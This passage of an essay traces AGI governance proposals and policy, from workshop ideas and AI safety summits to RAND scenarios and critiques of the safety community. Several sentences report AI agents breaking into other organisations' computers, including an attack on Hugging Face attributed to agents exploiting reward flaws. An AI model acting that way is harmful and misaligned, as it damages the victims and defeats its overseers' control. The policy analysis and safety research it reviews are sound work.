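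The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of getting countries to agree. Goertzel accepts that either one party would have to install the nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more than they do now. The first option would start a race to build the nanny. The second requires governments to cooperate so closely that they could probably sign an ordinary treaty instead.

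### A council, graded limits and a joint laboratory

The Foresight workshop discussed less drastic measures, including a system of graded limits with green, yellow and red levels of AI. Red would cover the most advanced hardware and systems that improve themselves. Duettmann says inspectors could monitor hardware fairly easily, but many of the software limits would be hard to enforce. A company could meet the hardware limit and still break the rule against self-improvement.

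Sam Altman and others had proposed a global council with members from every group that AGI would affect. Duettmann compares it to the United Nations, where many separate discussions can take place in one forum. The council could share the UN's weakness, since its decisions would have little effect unless members had a reason to obey them.

The workshop therefore considered enforcement by smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Two countries might each deposit some of their state secrets with a program that would publish a country's secrets if that country broke the rules. Neither side would have to trust the other to carry out the punishment. But someone would still have to report violations to the program, and Duettmann warns that hackers or software errors could also trigger publication. Depositing secrets would be a large risk for a country.

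The workshop's suggestion of a "CERN for AI" relied on rewards instead. At CERN, many countries split the cost of physics equipment and share the results. A joint AI laboratory would bring rival teams together, which Armstrong and colleagues also recommend. In their model, a team with no competitors has no reason to give up safety for speed.

It would be hard to keep a joint laboratory's knowledge from spreading. Shulman and Armstrong note that Britain drew on its part in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, when it built its own first bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union spied on the project. Members of an AI laboratory could take what they learned and start secret national projects. If the laboratory did stay ahead, its directors would have enormous power, and its members would have to agree on who could dismiss the directors.

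Duettmann doubts that appeals to the common good would overcome the incentive to cheat. She also mentions the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that one overconfident actor can do what all the others rightly decide against. If ten groups could each launch an AGI, and each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would launch it.

### One leader or several?

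Workshop participants disagreed about whether the world would be safer with one leading developer or several. Some thought a single leader could slow down without being overtaken, and the race model gives this view some support because a larger lead allows more precautions. But a leader may instead use its advantage to pull further ahead, which might provoke other countries.

The other side pointed to totalitarian governments as evidence that concentrated power corrupts, and wanted several actors to check one another. Duettmann records a reply that a powerful authority doesn't have to be oppressive, because it might forbid violence between people and otherwise leave them alone. But the authority would have to keep choosing restraint, and nobody else would be strong enough to make sure it did.

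A world with several powers has its own danger, because as technology develops, each power may occasionally gain a brief advantage in attack before the others work out a defence. It would then have a strong incentive to attack, since a rival might gain the next advantage. If the chance of such an attack were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one within fifty years would be 64 percent. Several powers might be safe in the long run only if defence stayed stronger than attack, or if each could always retaliate.

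Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different periods. A single leader is most useful while AGI is under development, since it doesn't have to hurry, but having several powers is more useful afterwards, when people need protection from whoever controls it. A country could in principle lead during development and share control later, but it would have to give up its advantage just when that advantage was greatest. Other countries would want a binding promise before then.

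### What governments have done since

Governments have come closer to creating a global council than to creating any of the other proposed institutions. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 gave more attention to the benefits of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. None of the summits created a body that could inspect a data centre or punish a country.

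The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio. The group resembles the expert body in Wilson's treaty, and its report gives governments a common account of the evidence. But the experts can't require anyone to act on their findings. The report also doesn't recommend particular policies, so readers who agree on the evidence may still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

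Other proposals are more ambitious. In late 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and monitor large collections of AI chips. The AI Futures Project's 2040 plan would need similar checks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges countries to regulate AI. Even if that is right, a country that ignored the obligation would probably face few consequences without a treaty to enforce it.

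Others want to win the race. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Like a CERN for AI, this programme would centralise the work, but it would tend to increase hostility between countries rather than reduce it.

The United States and China have made one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because neither country wanted to give up that control, and it does not provide for inspections. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026) reported that President Trump had rejected calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi.

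Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might reduce carelessness at the six companies, but it gives China no way to check what they are doing and no promise to slow down in return.

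Negotiations over autonomous weapons suggest how long an AGI treaty might take. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Duettmann notes that they agreed two years later to set up a formal group of experts. A decade after the talks began, they had no treaty and still disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. If talks on an AGI treaty started now and went no faster, there would still be none in 2036.

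## Who did the weighing, and who listened?

McGinnis and Posner wrote about AGI from outside the field, but many of the other early proposals came from people connected with a few small institutes. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. McGinnis took his definition of friendly AI from MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, the name it used until 2013. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, which began with nanotechnology, and later worked at FHI. Gubrud wrote his 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference.

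The list of participants in Duettmann's report shows how closely these institutes were connected. Of the 22 people at the Foresight workshop in August 2017, 12 worked at institutes that study the risks of AI. Four came from FHI, two each from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts, and one each from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Another three worked at Foresight and three at Google Brain or OpenAI. The other four included a former official of the US health department and people from a digital rights group and an internet archive. Nobody came from a trade union or a serving government, and every organisation on the list was American or British.

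Bostrom and colleagues drew on much the same circle for their policy paper. Flynn, one of the three authors, was at the workshop, and the 37 people they thank for comments include three more participants: Brundage, Grace and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They also thank Armstrong, Baum, Drexler, Hanson, Ord, Sandberg and Shulman. Dafoe, another author, had worked on Grace's 2017 survey of machine learning researchers. Duettmann cites that survey and an early version of the policy paper. A reader of all three documents might have thought that three separate groups were worried about AGI, when some of the same people had worked on each.

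Members of this circle still disagreed about much, including whether AGI should come as soon as possible or never. They also knew that a close group can mislead itself. Duettmann advises forecasters to take unfashionable views seriously and to seek information from outside their peer group. The workshop's organisers followed this advice only in part.

### Who paid for the work

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge grants from the European Research Council, which distributes public money, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, was a much larger donor. It committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI between 2015 and 2020, according to an impact case study by the University of Oxford.

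Bostrom's arguments helped to attract this money. Open Philanthropy's chief executive named *Superintelligence* as one of the things that convinced him the risk was important, and the organisation told Oxford that Bostrom's work on astronomical waste had influenced its early interest in the distant future. It also gave grants to FHI, Bostrom's institute. It is fairly normal for donors to fund academics whose arguments have persuaded them, but it means that the field's growth is weak evidence for its conclusions.

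### Baum's search for the developers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Baum wrote in 2017, was the first attempt to find all AGI developers. Governments and safety researchers could hardly influence these developers without knowing who they were. Baum searched papers, conference proceedings, websites and press articles. He recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, any military connections, any work on safety, and whether it published its code.

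Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries, mostly in companies and universities. Most published their code and did no active work on AGI safety. The academic projects tended to pursue knowledge and neglect safety, while a group of corporate projects worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity. Few projects had military connections, and almost all were in the United States or allied countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project based in Switzerland.

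The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) counted 72 projects in 37 countries, 60 percent more than the 45 Baum had counted in 2017. Nearly all of the increase came from a better search, which found 25 projects that Baum had missed and raised the 2017 count to 70. Thirteen of those 70 had since stopped and 15 new ones had started, so the number of projects had grown by two.

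Such counts are of limited use to a government because the largest project had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and a regulator needs to know which few projects are likely to succeed. Baum's list of the three largest was a reasonably good guide. DeepMind and OpenAI are still among the leaders, but the Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing AGI, and the list could not include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Baum also had to rely on what developers said publicly. Hardly any companies listed profit as a goal, and he doubted that they were telling the whole truth.

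His warning about money was more useful than the counts. He thought policy could become much harder if AGI research became profitable for companies in the near term, and it has. The 2020 survey also found no large government projects and suggested that governments might act mainly as regulators, though few governments at the time thought there was much to regulate.

### What the White House heard in 2016

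In 2016 the White House science office held a workshop on the safety and control of AI and asked the public for advice. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of the replies. FHI recommended four research topics: supervising AI when human feedback is rare, making sure people can interrupt it, stopping it from exploiting flaws in its reward, and teaching it what its users want. The advice about rewards proved especially relevant ten years later, when Bengio explained in similar terms why agents had attacked Hugging Face.

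Other organisations told the White House not to worry about superintelligence. The AAAI, the professional society whose panel had been sceptical in 2009, wrote that most AI researchers were still sceptical. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". A technology centre at the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume machines can become conscious. That was a poor objection, because Omohundro's argument about resources also applies to machines that aren't conscious. But Boeing's respondent wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

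The sceptics and the worried agreed on more than their language suggests. The AAAI also wanted public money for safety research, and it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions that people could not otherwise supervise.

In October 2016 the White House concluded that general AI was at least decades away and that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near- and medium-term policies would be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said governments should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund some research into longer-term ones.

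Computer security is worthwhile even if the fears about AI are mistaken, but a treaty limiting AI training would then be expensive and pointless. The White House could ignore such measures only if it had decades to spare. To support long-range forecasting, it cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. The date matches Müller and Bostrom's result, which was influenced considerably by responses from people who attended AGI conferences. If that was the survey, officials used evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute while setting aside the institute's main concern.

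MIRI was pleased that the report took long-term research seriously at all. But in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) complained that the White House report reported comparisons between AI and advances in mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison.

President Obama said in an interview at about the same time that it would be prudent to look for benchmarks that would let people see general intelligence coming over three to five decades and work out what to do. Researchers had suggested some to the White House, such as a robot that could do all the housework, or a single method that replaced many specialised ones. The single method arrived first, with language models, and it took years rather than decades. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown.

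### The House of Lords and Oxford's claim of influence

*AI in the UK*, published by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in April 2018, reached a conclusion similar to the White House's. The committee had discussed superintelligence but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It reported "little to no progress" towards AGI, based on one professor's written evidence. It used "AI" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, and thought new laws specifically for AI were not yet appropriate.

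Oxford gives a more flattering account in the case study it submitted to a national assessment of university research. It points out that Bostrom gave evidence to the Lords committee in October 2017, and that the committee then recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI and asked that grant applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. The second recommendation is close to FHI's concerns, but almost any university would have asked for the first. Oxford does not mention that the committee also played down the danger Bostrom was best known for.

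Oxford has a stronger claim to have influenced the House of Commons science committee, which recommended a standing commission on AI after hearing from FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt. The case study also gives good evidence that Bostrom reached the public, as his book had sold over 250,000 copies in 31 languages.

The early writers probably had more influence on companies than on governments. FHI and DeepMind published joint research on how to interrupt an AI safely, and Brundage led a 2020 report on AI safety with OpenAI, which promised to adopt several of its recommendations. Tom Brown, who attended the Foresight workshop while at Google Brain, and Jack Clark, whom Bostrom and colleagues thank, later co-founded Anthropic. Brundage joined OpenAI and Dafoe joined Google DeepMind. Some of the people who had warned about a race were therefore working for companies in that race, where they could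 make development safer but also helped their employers compete.

### Established think tanks take over

By 2025, large organisations with long experience of advising governments were working on AGI. One was RAND, known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy. Its paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures, sorted by who gains power and by whether one developer dominates or several compete.

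| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues based their work on a RAND method called assumption-based planning. Planners write down what must be true for a plan or scenario to hold, then choose signposts that would show if an assumption was failing. The team assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, drafted scenarios from the existing literature, and revised them after 26 interviews. They chose scenarios with large effects over likely ones.

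Posner, Jones and Bostrom asked how much risk was worth taking, so their answers depended on the probabilities. Scenario planners mostly leave probabilities out. They ask what a government would wish it had done if a particular future arrived, which is useful when nobody can agree on the odds. But a government can't prepare equally for eight futures, and some preparations conflict. Putting all American development into one project would make both the New '90s and AGI Coup scenarios more likely. Choosing between preparations therefore requires estimating the probabilities that the method left out.

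Scenario work also depends on whom the planners consult. Pavel and colleagues interviewed mainly AI experts and acknowledge that their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. They take a forecast date from a later survey by Grace and refer readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the dangers, so some of their material still came from the early circle.

RAND also runs exercises in which participants advise an imaginary president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise. Participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety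 were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The government had no quick way to check the company's claim, a practical weakness that could easily be overlooked in a philosophical argument about AGI.

Participants in these exercises face a crisis that RAND wrote, so their choices are weak evidence of what a real government would do. The exercises are more useful as training. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of them, partly with philanthropic gifts.

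RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives Europe more direct advice. It argues that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe understands too little about the most advanced AI and has too little influence over its supply. It mainly recommends that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from someone with high political standing and technical credibility, ideally within six months. European leaders are more likely to act on advice they have commissioned themselves.

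### Measures nobody should regret

In September 2025 about 80 people, including two members of Congress, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes broad support for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrived. The options include government testing of AI models, war games, regular exchanges of information with AI companies, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI could work, because private companies in several countries already do most of the research.

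The World Economic Forum took the same approach. Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute, lead its Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence. In May 2026 the council argued that policymakers should concentrate on preparing rather than predicting. In July it suggested that advances in computer attack and defence might show progress in AI earlier than ordinary benchmarks do.

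The Foresight workshop and the White House had recommended much the same thing years earlier, and the limitation hasn't changed. A rule that blocked dangerous models might be the most important measure if the danger is large, but it isn't a no-regrets measure, because it would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small.

British officials have also changed their tone. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, accepts that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". A parliamentary committee on human rights has questioned Yampolskiy, whose proposals for research review boards had attracted little official interest. A Labour MP has introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes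 that such bills rarely become law.

### Did a narrow group set the agenda?

Some critics think the institutes and their donors gave the public a distorted idea of AI. In a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described overlapping communities, influenced by effective altruism and concern for the distant future, that sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in the same journal that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

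Others object to the goal itself. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center argues that the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence concentrates power and resources in an engineering elite. It recommends that funders support technology that helps people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) rejects even the term "artificial intelligence", calling it a marketing term coined in the 1950s to attract a grant and now applied to unrelated technologies, from chess programs to machine translation. Her objection was stronger when each task needed its own program. One commercial model can now translate a letter, write software and prove a theorem, though predicting the shape of a protein still usually takes a specialised system.

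The most common complaint is that AGI drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The official reports of 2016 and 2018 show little sign of this, since they put present problems first and gave AGI a few paragraphs. The complaint better fits the period around the 2023 Bletchley summit. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, another House of Lords committee found in 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that a few companies might capture their regulators.

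Defenders can reply that an argument isn't wrong just because a rich donor likes it. The sceptics had interests too, since the Chamber of Commerce represents companies that expect to profit from AI, and those companies spent far more than Open Philanthropy's $20 million a year. Above all, some of the warnings came true. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers, which is both a present harm and the kind of behaviour that FHI in 2016 wanted the government to study.

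These replies address the charge that the warnings were false, but a narrow group can also overlook things. The Foresight workshop included computer security experts and discussed computer security in detail, but it only listed ideas for supporting people who lost their income. A trade unionist or a tax official would probably have asked who would pay for that support. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* puts part of the blame on people outside the group, arguing that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with advanced AI and has left the debate to the right.

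### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's alternative

For years, people who stressed AI's present harms often doubted that it would become very powerful, and people who expected very powerful AI often paid little attention to how slowly institutions change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were closer to the first group. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

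Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take a position between the two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They plot views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues score high on both. They accept that AI will be transformative, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

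They want major reforms of institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They have also founded a research organisation to study the obstacles and the prospect of AI improving itself. This overlaps with the Foresight workshop's work on computer security, which would protect people whether an attack came from a criminal, a foreign government or an AI.

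But the obstacles may delay benefits more than harms. A hospital has to test a diagnostic AI, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using it, while someone who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers can skip these steps. This makes resilience more urgent, but resilience also depends on institutions that change slowly. The hospital has to replace its insecure software before an attack, and that may take years.
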